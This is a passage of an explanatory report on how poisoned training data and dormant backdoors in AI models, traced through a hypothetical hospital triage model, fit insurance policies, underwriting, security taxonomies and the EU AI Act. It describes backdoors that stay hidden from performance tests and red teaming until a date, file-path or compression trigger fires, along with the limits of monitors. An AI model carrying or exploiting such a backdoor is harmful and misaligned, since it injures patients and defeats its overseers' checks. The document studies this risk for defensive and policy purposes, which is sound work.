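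### One poisoned model, several policies

Companies buy separate policies for different kinds of claim.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Claim it might fit | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and property damage | A patient suffers because treatment came late | New AI exclusions |
| Product liability, often part of general liability | Injury from a product after its sale | The same patient says the model was defective | New AI exclusions |
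| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services | The hospital has to replace the model | Usually excludes bodily injury |
| Cyber | The costs of attacks and data breaches | The developer has to clean its training data | May require a break-in; usually excludes bodily injury |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims about how managers ran the company | Shareholders say the board hid poor data checks | Broad AI exclusions |
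| Employment practices | Discrimination claims by workers and applicants | A hiring model rejects older applicants | Often doesn't cover patients or borrowers |

*The End of 'Silent AI'*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, calls this "classification risk" because cover depends less on the technology than on how the claimant words the claim. The claimant's lawyer therefore has some influence over which insurer pays. Insurance is more likely to cover a claim that the developer was careless than a claim that it caused harm deliberately, because insurers commonly exclude deliberate harm.

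One event can also fall under several types of policy. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the law firm Hunton pointed out in *Rogue AI* that such an incident could lead to cyber, product liability and professional liability claims at once. Poisoned data in the triage model could likewise lead to claims from patients, the hospital and the developer's shareholders.

Cyber insurance may not cover poisoning. Many cyber policies cover unauthorised access to the insured company's computers, but someone who poisons a public web page doesn't break into the developer's systems. Some insurers are also adding cyber exclusions for algorithmic bias or "model manipulation", according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, and "model manipulation" could easily include poisoning.

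General liability policies cover accidents, and according to the same article, insurers are likely to dispute whether harm from an AI system counts as one. In February 2026, a Delaware court ruled in *Hartford v. Instagram* that insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over its platforms. *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (Malone and O'Neill, 2026) describes those lawsuits as accusing Meta of deliberately exploiting children's psychological vulnerabilities. A developer that did not know its training data was poisoned would have a better argument that the harm was accidental.

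Insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which creates what Fenwick calls "gap risk". For example, technology E&O policies usually exclude bodily injury because general liability policies cover it. If the developer's general liability insurer excludes AI, neither policy covers the patient's claim.

### Occurrence and claims-made policies

General liability insurance is usually written on an occurrence basis, which means that the policy in force when the patient is hurt applies, regardless of when the data was poisoned or the model was released. If a poisoned triage model delays a patient's treatment in March 2029 and the patient has a stroke that day, the developer's 2029 policy applies, even if the patient sues in 2032.

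The other main policies, including technology E&O, cyber and D&O, are usually claims-made. If the hospital first demands money from the developer in September 2031, the 2031 policy applies. These policies often exclude mistakes made before a retroactive date. The developer's mistake was probably failing to check its data in 2026, or releasing the model in January 2027. If the developer changed insurers and accepted a retroactive date of January 2028, the 2031 policy would not cover the hospital's claim.

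Many claims-made policies let a company report a problem before anyone sues, and treat later claims about it as if they had been made on the date of the report. The developer should therefore report the problem as soon as the hospital discovers it in June 2031. If it waits, the insurer may exclude the triage model from coverage at renewal.

The difference also matters if the developer goes out of business in 2030. It would probably have no claims-made coverage when the claims arrived, unless it had bought an extended reporting period. Its 2029 occurrence policy would still cover injuries from that year, so patients might recover something from the insurer.

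A small bias spreads its harm over several occurrence policies. If each of the 28 or so extra errors a year in the triage example caused an immediate injury, about 28 injuries would fall under each of the 2029 and 2030 policies, and about 12 under the 2031 policy before the bias was discovered. Nobody could say which patients the bias had injured, but the hospital's records would show the year in which each patient was hurt.

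### Injuries that stay hidden

The year is harder to determine when an injury develops slowly. American courts faced this problem with asbestos, because workers inhaled the fibres for years and often fell ill decades later. The manufacturers' policies covered injury during the policy period, but courts disagreed about when the injury happened. They developed four theories of what triggers a policy (in a different sense from a backdoor's trigger).

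Under the exposure theory, coverage comes from the policies in force while the worker was inhaling fibres, because each fibre does a little damage. A federal appeals court adopted this theory in *Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980). Under the manifestation theory, which another court adopted in *Eagle-Picher v. Liberty Mutual* (1982), coverage comes from the policy in force when doctors could first diagnose the disease.

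Under the injury-in-fact theory, a policy applies if it was in force when the body was actually damaged, which may be well before anyone could diagnose the disease. The theory became prominent through *American Home Products v. Liberty Mutual* (1984), a case about DES and other drugs, and the same appeals court later applied it to asbestos. Under the continuous theory, from *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), every policy in force from first exposure to manifestation applies.

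The four theories give the same answer for the patient who had a stroke in March 2029, but different answers for the patient in the earlier example whose treatment was delayed in 2029 and whose kidney damage showed no symptoms until June 2039. Suppose the developer bought a policy each calendar year. Suppose also that medical evidence shows the kidney damage began in 2032 and grew steadily worse, and that doctors could not have diagnosed it before the symptoms appeared.

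| Theory | Stroke in March 2029 | Kidney damage with symptoms in June 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2029 | 2029 |
| Manifestation | 2029 | 2039 |
| Injury-in-fact | 2029 | 2032 to 2039 |
| Continuous | 2029 | 2029 to 2039 |

The policies from 2026 to 2028 do not apply under any of the theories. A dormant backdoor differs from an asbestos fibre that has not yet caused disease because the fibre is already in the patient's body, while the backdoor is only in the model's weights. The developer could argue that the poison damaged the model itself in 2026, but the standard general liability form covers damage to tangible property and states that electronic data is not tangible.

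If several policies apply, a court also has to divide the cost between them. Suppose the kidney patient wins $1.1 million, the court uses the continuous theory, and the developer's policies exclude AI from 2031 onwards. Some states, such as New Jersey, spread the loss over the years. If the court divided it equally, it would assign $100,000 to each of the 11 years. The insurers for 2029 and 2030 would pay $200,000 in total, and the developer might have to pay the other $900,000 itself. In California, the developer could generally collect the whole amount from any one policy without the exclusion, up to that policy's limit.

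These theories come from older policy forms. Since 2001, the standard form has also excluded injuries that the insured company knew about before the policy began, including any later worsening. If the developer knew in 2031 that a particular patient had been hurt, its 2032 policy would not cover that patient's further decline. The exclusion would not affect the kidney patient, whose injury nobody knew about until 2039.

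### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. A general liability policy that covers bodily injury would normally apply if the triage model injured a patient, whether or not the insurer had considered AI when writing the policy.

Insurers are now ending this silence, partly because they find the losses hard to predict. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduced in full:

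- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy section for products and completed work.

CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 could therefore exclude a patient's injury claim, but CG 40 48 would not. All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-based system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses".

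This definition clearly covers a fine-tuned chatbot, but it may not cover a triage model that only ranks patients. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article for insurance agents, distinguishes AI that processes data to make decisions from AI that creates new content. The developer could use that distinction to argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, and the insurer would answer that a ranking is a "response". Courts usually resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer, so the developer would have a reasonable chance of winning.

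W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much broader "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It applies to claims based on, arising out of or attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. The exclusion defines AI to include systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would apply to a triage model of any design.

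*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to London insurers, gives the full wording of the exclusion and lists data poisoning among the AI risks their policies may have to cover. The exclusion applies to AI developed or used by any person, not just the insured company. A labelling contractor that uses no AI could therefore have no E&O cover if a customer sued it for supplying poisoned data for a model.

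It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted these exclusions. A founder of Testudo, a company that sells AI liability cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's forms immediately, but he had a commercial interest in saying so. By August 2026, insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use the forms, and a lawyer quoted in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) thought this probably meant they would soon adopt them. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* also describes plans for similar options in small-business and farm policies.

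Insurers and policyholders may now disagree about whether older policies, written without the exclusions, cover AI. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, argues that insurers would not need the exclusions if existing policies didn't already cover AI. PropertyCasualty360's analysis supports both sides. It describes the forms as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI, but adds that attaching them will generally reduce cover.

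Policyholders probably have the better argument, because a general promise to cover bodily injury applies whatever the cause of the injury, unless the policy excludes that cause. This argument matters most for harm that has already happened. If a biased medical model injured patients in 2024, an exclusion added in 2026 would not change the hospital's or the developer's 2024 occurrence policies. The argument doesn't help the triage developer, because its model hurt nobody until 2029.

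### How wide is "arising out of"?

Insurers can argue that "arising out of" requires only a fairly loose connection. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, by Shumaker, another American law firm, explains that AI does not necessarily have to be the only cause of the loss. On this reading, an exclusion could apply to almost any claim in which an AI system played a part. The insurer Hamilton has used even broader wording, excluding claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* on Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders.

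Policyholder Pulse sets out several arguments for a narrower reading. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have refused to apply them to claims only remotely connected with the excluded conduct. They have also found coverage where the injury could have happened without that conduct. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, an American insurer generally has to defend all of it.

These arguments would help the hospital more than the developer. Suppose the model ranks a patient too low and a nurse then ignores the patient's worsening symptoms. The patient could sue the hospital for the nurse's mistake as well as for using the model, and the insurer might have to defend both claims. The developer has no similar human error to point to. Its model gave the wrong ranking, so if the model counts as generative AI, even a narrow reading of the exclusion would probably bar coverage.

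The developer's best argument might be that the exclusion makes its coverage illusory. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes nearly all of a policy's coverage. This argument would be weak against CG 40 47, because a general liability policy would still cover a claim from a visitor who slipped in the developer's office. It would be stronger against CG 35 08 if the developer sold only generative AI, since almost no product claims would be left to insure. The insurer would reply that the exclusion was clear and that the developer agreed to it.

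Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty when they renew their policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* recommends negotiating for narrower wording than "arising out of" and for exceptions that preserve cover for bodily injury or incidental use of AI. A hospital that buys the triage model would benefit from the bodily injury exception.

No court appears to have decided how far any of these exclusions reach. In July 2026, the lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that there was still no leading case and that she expected the first disputes to involve E&O and D&O policies. *Hartford v. Instagram* did not concern an AI exclusion, so it doesn't settle the question.

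### Policies that name data poisoning

A few insurers have instead expanded their coverage. In October 2024, AXA XL (2024) announced an addition to its cyber policy for companies that build their own generative AI models. It covers data poisoning, including contamination of training data that did not come from the client. A company with this coverage might not have to show that someone broke into its computers, which is difficult.

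AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, a product sheet from January 2025, describes data poisoning as "a type of cyber-attack". A developer whose contractor misread the labelling instructions might therefore have no claim. Even after a real attack, the developer could struggle to prove that someone corrupted the data deliberately. An insured company generally has to show that a loss falls within the cover, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. If nobody can establish how the data went wrong, the uncertainty would hurt a developer claiming under this endorsement but help one contesting an exclusion.

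AXA XL mentions data cleanup and litigation among the costs of poisoning, but the addition may not cover injured patients. Two AXA XL managers, Rodriguez Sanz and Vauterin, write in *Generative AI* (2025) that general or product liability insurance might instead cover physical harm from a malfunctioning AI system. If the triage developer bought the addition in 2028, its claim in 2031 would also depend on whether the contract covered data poisoned in 2026.

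The hospital would need a different product because it uses the triage model but did not build it. Testudo designed a claims-made policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, and it covers bodily injury caused by relying on the model's output. According to Independent Agent, Testudo would not initially insure generative AI developers, or vendors that adapt someone else's model, because traditional policies such as technology E&O already cover them. But technology E&O usually excludes bodily injury, so a developer whose general liability policy excludes AI could have no cover for an injured patient's claim.

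Fenwick suggests that companies could fill such gaps with a captive, an insurance company that they own. They can write its policy to cover losses that their other policies exclude. But the captive's money comes largely from its owner, so this is more realistic for a large developer than for a small company that fine-tuned someone else's model.

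## How can an insurer price a risk with almost no loss history?

An insurer can test an AI system to estimate how often it makes ordinary mistakes, but no test shows how often hidden backdoors will cause losses. Claims data can't provide that estimate either, because nobody has confirmed a loss from poisoned training data. Early loss figures understate the risk because the harm can be delayed, and a single poisoned model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. For now, insurers mostly protect themselves with exclusions and low coverage limits.

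### What goes into a premium

A premium has to cover the losses an insurer expects, its expenses, and the chance that losses turn out much worse:

premium = frequency × severity + charge for uncertainty and capital + expenses

Frequency is the expected number of losses a year, and severity is their average cost. If a company has a 0.5% chance each year of a $2 million loss, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer also needs capital to pay claims in a bad year, and its investors want a return on that money.

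Insurers have sometimes priced new technology with very little data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the example of nuclear power. Insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. The insurers also sent engineers to inspect the plants. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the idea that insurers can price AI risk too.

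Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of missing claims data for AI agents. Performance tests would estimate how often failures occur, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, would show how bad a failure could be. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a triage model that misranks 4% of urgent patients in a test would probably get the same score if its weights also contained a dormant backdoor.

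To price the backdoor, an underwriter would have to multiply several guesses:

frequency = chance the model is poisoned × chance the trigger occurs that year × chance it then causes a loss

If an underwriter guesses that the chance of poisoning is 1% and multiplies it by guesses of 10% and 50% for the other two probabilities, the loss frequency is 0.05% a year, and the expected annual cost of a $2 million loss is $1,000. If the chance of poisoning is 5%, the expected cost is $5,000. The underwriter can't determine from available data which figure is closer.

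### Claims that arrive late

Suppose claims arrive an average of four years after the injury and the delays follow an exponential curve, a common simple model of waiting times. The share reported within t years is:

share reported = 1 − e^(−t/4)

After one year, an insurer can expect to have received about 22% of its eventual claims. If it has received two by then, it should expect about nine in total (2 ÷ 0.22). Insurers call the other seven "incurred but not reported" and have to set money aside for them. An insurer that based its next premium on the two claims alone would charge less than a quarter of what it needs for losses.

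The answer depends heavily on the average delay, which nobody has measured for poisoned models.

| Average delay | Share reported within one year | Eventual claims if two have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 3 |
| 2 years | 39% | 5 |
| 4 years | 22% | 9 |
| 8 years | 12% | 17 |

Two claims are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the four-year average is correct, the 95% range for the expected total is about one to 33. If no claims had arrived after a year, the expected total could still be as high as about 14.

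This method would fail for a backdoor with a date trigger. If the date falls in 2029, the model causes no injuries in 2027 or 2028, and scaling up zero claims gives zero. Using the exponential curve also means assuming that people discover their injuries independently. In the triage example, many patients would learn the cause in June 2031, when the hospital found the fault, so their claims could arrive within a few months of each other.

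With a claims-made policy, the insurer avoids much of this wait because it can change the price or terms at each renewal. The policyholder then bears the risk that cover will become expensive or unavailable before the claims arrive.

Trout and colleagues argue that delay is less of a problem for AI than for toxic chemicals, because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months. Replacing a model stops it from injuring more people, but it doesn't undo past injuries, and the new model may learn from the same poisoned pages. A hospital may also keep using a triage model for years after its developer has released newer ones.

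### One model, a thousand losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that a bad year for one client is an ordinary year for most others. Accumulation, where many insured losses share one cause, removes that protection. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are connected, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is very different:

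Independent losses: $2 million × √(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ $4.5 million

All depend on one model: $2 billion × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ $141 million

| | Independent losses | One poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About five losses, $10 million | No losses |
| Bad year | 12 losses, $24 million | 1,000 losses, $2 billion |
| How often losses reach or exceed the bad year | About once in 180 years | Once in 200 years |

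If investors want 10% a year on the capital behind the policies, the premium depends heavily on whether the losses are independent. If they are, the insurer needs $14 million beyond its expected losses to survive the bad year, which adds about $1,400 to each company's premium. If all the companies depend on one model, the insurer needs $1.99 billion, which adds about $199,000 and brings the premium to about $209,000 a year. Few companies would pay that for $2 million of cover against a loss they expect once in 200 years.

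The insurer might not notice that it was charging too little. It would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and those years would look like evidence that the risk was small.

Spreading clients over several models helps. Dividing the 1,000 companies equally among five unrelated models would reduce the standard deviation to about $63 million. A bad year would occur about once every 40 years, but would usually cost $400 million rather than $2 billion. This works only if the five developers did not train on the same poisoned data.

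The trigger also affects how many losses occur and when. A date could activate the backdoor at all 1,000 companies on one day, while a file path containing one company's name would probably produce a single loss. A backdoor that activates when customers compress the model would spread losses over several years.

According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply over 80% of the business market for the general-purpose models that other companies build on. They see some protection in the variety of models each developer offers and in many customers' backup arrangements with a second developer. Backups help when a model stops working, but they help much less when a poisoned model appears to work normally, because nobody knows to switch.

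If losses reached $2 billion in a year, reinsurers, which insure other insurers, could pay for much of them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in 2026 that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that such losses are hard to model with existing methods (described in Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). The Royal Gazette quotes Gallagher Re's advice to reinsurers, which includes measuring their total exposure, treating AI as a risk to the whole market and building in aggregation limits.

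Another broker, Lockton Re, raised similar concerns in a report written with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* adds that a European Systemic Risk Board study found the same danger in relying on a few AI providers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and meant to sell new policies. A sales motive wouldn't change the arithmetic of shared losses, but the assumed 0.5% chance needs evidence.

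In January 2026, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, published examples of AI losses for each class of insurance. In one example, an AI-controlled water system contaminates drinking water and people claim on their health policies. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to produce AI disaster scenarios with estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

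### What underwriters ask and what they can measure

An insurer needs to know which clients use which models to add up its exposure, and many insurers don't know. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants. The survey found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data about it.

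Trout and colleagues list questions that underwriters should ask, including whether the system acts by itself or only makes recommendations, how much people supervise it, how the company controls changes to it, and where its training data came from. The answers about data and model versions are the most relevant to poisoning. An insurer can't use them to confirm that a model is clean, but it can learn, for example, that 300 clients have fine-tuned the same downloaded checkpoint. Clients also give wrong answers, sometimes because they misunderstand the questions.

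Certification gives the underwriter evidence from an outside check. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to combine it with independent audits and insurance. To be certified, an agent must pass performance tests, which are repeated every quarter. According to Trout and colleagues' own comparison, however, AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model, so a certificate would offer little reassurance if those companies' training data was poisoned.

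Limiting what an agent can do may reduce the damage from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The rule is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but it would not necessarily stop Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, because the trigger came from the user's own request. An agent that reads nothing untrusted could still have the other two permissions, which are enough to steal data.

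Performance cover is easier to price because it pays according to a measured error rate. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold this kind of cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. As CSIS explains, the insurer and client agree on a target for the model's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers underperformance, false answers and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million.

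For the triage model, such a policy might pay if more than 4.5% of urgent patients were ranked too low in a year. With 2,800 urgent patients, a clean model with a true rate of 4% would exceed that threshold by chance in about 9% of years, while a biased model with a true rate of 5% would exceed it in about 89%. The hospital could therefore collect without proving that anyone had poisoned the data. But someone would have to review the cases to measure the error rate, and a backdoor that misranked only three patients a year, even if all three died, would raise that rate by just 0.1 percentage points.

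| Practice | Ordinary errors and untriggered bias | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tests and red teaming | Measure errors; can miss a small bias | Usually miss it without the trigger |
| Questions about models and data | Help explain a bias found later | Show shared exposure, but don't detect the backdoor |
| AIUC-1 certification | Requires repeated tests | No controls for suppliers of the underlying model |
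| Performance cover | Pays when errors pass a threshold | Pays only if the payload is common enough to affect the average |
| Sublimits and shared-event clauses | Limit the payout | Limit the payout |

### Limits and shared-event clauses

An insurer that can't estimate a loss can still limit what it pays. A sublimit caps one kind of loss within a larger policy, so a $10 million policy might pay no more than $500,000 for AI claims. If all 1,000 companies in the earlier example had that sublimit, the bad year would cost the insurer $500 million instead of $2 billion, and the companies would bear the other $1.5 billion.

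Shared-event clauses, usually called aggregation clauses, determine when several claims count as one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state whether similar errors from "one bad dataset" are a single loss. Suppose 28 patients each win $300,000 from the developer, a total of $8.4 million:

| Policy terms | 28 separate losses | One shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays up to $1 million per loss, no deductible | $8.4 million | $1 million |
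| Pays up to $5 million per loss, after a $250,000 deductible | $1.4 million | $5 million |

The same clause can therefore help either side, depending on the limit and the deductible, which is the part of each loss the developer pays. Whoever invokes the clause would also have to show that one dataset caused all 28 errors, and current methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often unreliable.

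Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses that come from a supplier's model, to control accumulation. They suggest that claims staff could check whether the exclusion applies by rerunning the prompts on the supplier's model without the client's additions. This test would give the wrong answer if a backdoor barely shows until the model is fine-tuned on clean data, as in two of Hu and colleagues' models. Claims staff could then blame the client for poison that came from the supplier.

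### Loss data, independent checks and a federal backstop

CSIS proposes several public measures to make AI easier to insure. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the research, developed one of them, the licensing of independent verification organisations.

The first measure is a national incident database at NIST. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, much as American pilots report near misses, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. For delayed poisoning, the database would need to record both when the harm began and when someone discovered it, so that insurers can estimate reporting delays. It should also record the exact model version, because a strange error that means little at one hospital would justify an investigation if it appeared at 20 hospitals using the same model. The database would still miss harm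 that nobody had recognised.

Government-licensed independent verification organisations would check AI systems against published risk standards. They could check whether a developer keeps data records and reruns its tests after each update, though no audit can yet show that a model has no backdoor. Law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the inspectors would need a public licence, that state bills bar them from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers relying on their work would still have their own money at risk. These rules would help, but inspectors who depend on repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

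For disasters too large for private insurers, CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The government provides a backstop for losses beyond both layers. CSIS cites a possible AI version from Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. In the earlier $2 billion example, private cover would pay the first $500 million, the industry fund the other $1.5 billion, and the government nothing.

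The main objection to the backstop is moral hazard, which means people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme created after the September 11 attacks has had this effect and works in practice as a subsidy. CSIS answers that under its plan the industry would lose its own money first. The plan would also delay the backstop until there was enough loss data to set the layers sensibly.

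That answer works better for the industry as a whole than for any one developer. If ten developers shared the $1.5 billion equally, the one that had failed to check its data would pay only $150 million of it. The fund could reduce this problem by charging careless developers more. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up peer inspections and received insurance discounts for good results.

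The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI will be as hard to insure as many people fear, and expect a specialised market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a backstop can do harm even if it never pays out, because companies that expect a rescue may take larger risks.

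A nuclear accident also happens at a known place and time, but the harm from a poisoned model may not, so the law would have to define what counts as one AI catastrophe and when it happened. CSIS points to the dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024. A model released in 2027 that injured people from 2029 to 2031 could cause a similar dispute unless the law specified which year counted as the date of the catastrophe and whether a developer that joined the industry fund in 2030 had to help pay.

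## How do security standards and public rules classify this risk?

Security standards classify a poisoned model by what the attacker did, while most incident laws depend on whether the model has hurt anyone. A dormant backdoor can therefore match entries in several security catalogues without counting as a reportable incident. The main exceptions are in EU law, where the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to warn regulators about a danger before it causes harm. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

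### Four schemes for one attack

NIST's taxonomy, published in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage, such as the system's availability, the integrity of its output or the privacy of its data. Backdoor poisoning is numbered NISTAML.023, and targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers in a few chosen cases, is NISTAML.024. Publishing a doctored language model is a supply-chain attack, NISTAML.051. An investigator who has only the finished weights may not know which number to use, because planted documents and direct edits to the weights can produce the same behaviour. NIST has reported an error on the page of the report that contains part of this index, so anyone recording a number should check for corrections.

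MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attackers' techniques in *ATLAS* (2026). Its entry for training data poisoning, AML.T0020, covers both backdoors and biased behaviour. An older version, *Poison Training Data*, described only a hidden vulnerability "activated at a later time". Other entries may apply depending on how the attack is carried out. Tampering by an outside labelling service falls under the entry *Data*, a type of supply-chain compromise, and Ding and colleagues' counting module would be a change to the model's architecture.

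MITRE rates training data poisoning as "Realized", meaning that someone has used it in a real incident. This is consistent with the lack of confirmed losses from hidden backdoors, because the incident need not involve one. One of MITRE's case studies is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, so the harm was not delayed. MITRE gives the lower rating "Demonstrated" to poisoning a model's weights, even though it lists training on poisoned data as one way to do this.

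OWASP, a volunteer security community, writes for people who build applications. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that a backdoor can turn a model into a "sleeper agent". It also lists unverified training data as a cause of biased or wrong output, so it covers accidents that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. Poisoning ranks fifth in OWASP's 2026 top ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list only ranks risks against each other, so the drop from fourth place doesn't mean that poisoning has become rarer.

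The fourth scheme is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It treats data supply chain risks, maliciously modified data, and data drift (change over time in the data a system receives) as separate categories. The chapter on maliciously modified data also covers honest mistakes, including statistical bias and accidental duplicates.

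NSA treats slow change as a sign of drift and abrupt, dramatic change as a sign of an attack. This rule works poorly for poisoned training data. A bias that is active from the day of release causes no change for a monitor to detect. In the triage example, the error rate rises in January 2029, but only from 4% to 5%, which is not a dramatic change. Abrupt changes can also be innocent. One example of drift in NSA's guidance is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which could happen overnight.

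The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. That may help if the examples taught the model a false belief, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it does little against backdoors.

The NSA says companies that buy data or models should strongly consider asking the supplier to certify that its systems are free from known compromised data. The triage developer could honestly have signed such a certificate in January 2027, because nobody knew about the poisoned data.

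All four schemes are voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that organisations are "encouraged" to review the guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal standard or defence. A court could still use these documents as evidence of what a careful developer should have known.

### Why vulnerability registers don't fit

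Companies learn about flaws in ordinary software from public registers, the best known of which is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A CVE record identifies a flaw and the affected versions of a product, and usually points to a fix. This works even for deliberate backdoors, such as the one an engineer discovered in March 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux. The record listed versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as affected, and users could return to an earlier version.

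A poisoned model is much harder to describe in this form. It has no faulty line of code to cite, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that people may not be able to audit a model's weights as they can open-source software. The list of affected versions is also uncertain, because customers fine-tune, compress and merge models. With an attack like Zhan and colleagues', a record listing only the published version could miss the compressed copies that cause harm.

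The usual fixes are also unreliable, because a repaired model or an earlier version may still contain the backdoor. Publishing the trigger would help customers test their copies, but it would also show attackers how to use the backdoor before anyone had repaired it. A slow bias fits vulnerability registers even less well, because they are meant for weaknesses that someone can exploit.

The OWASP list (2026) links its risks to CWE, a catalogue of types of weakness. This gives engineers common labels for the risks, but a hospital can't use them to find out whether its model is affected.

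The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a stricter test for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A backdoor that nobody has used would not trigger this requirement. The Act also exempts medical devices.

### Data duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act mentions data poisoning by name and requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. Finding a backdoor would not by itself prove that the developer violated the article, since appropriate measures may have failed. Article 10 is the main provision for honest mistakes. It requires data to be as free of errors as possible and requires providers to look for harmful biases.

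Emergency triage and credit scoring are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The triage model came out in January 2027, so these duties would not apply to it unless the developer significantly changed its design after they began. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

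The record-keeping rules are better suited to harms that appear quickly than to delayed ones. Hospitals and developers must keep a system's logs for at least six months. Unless other rules required more, the hospital could delete its January 2029 logs that summer, almost two years before it discovered the problem. The developer must keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of where the training data came from, but it doesn't have to keep the data itself.

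The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, must also test them adversarially, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The provisions don't mention data poisoning, but the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, so it could investigate a suspected backdoor without waiting for the developer to report it.

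### Suspected, confirmed or harmful?

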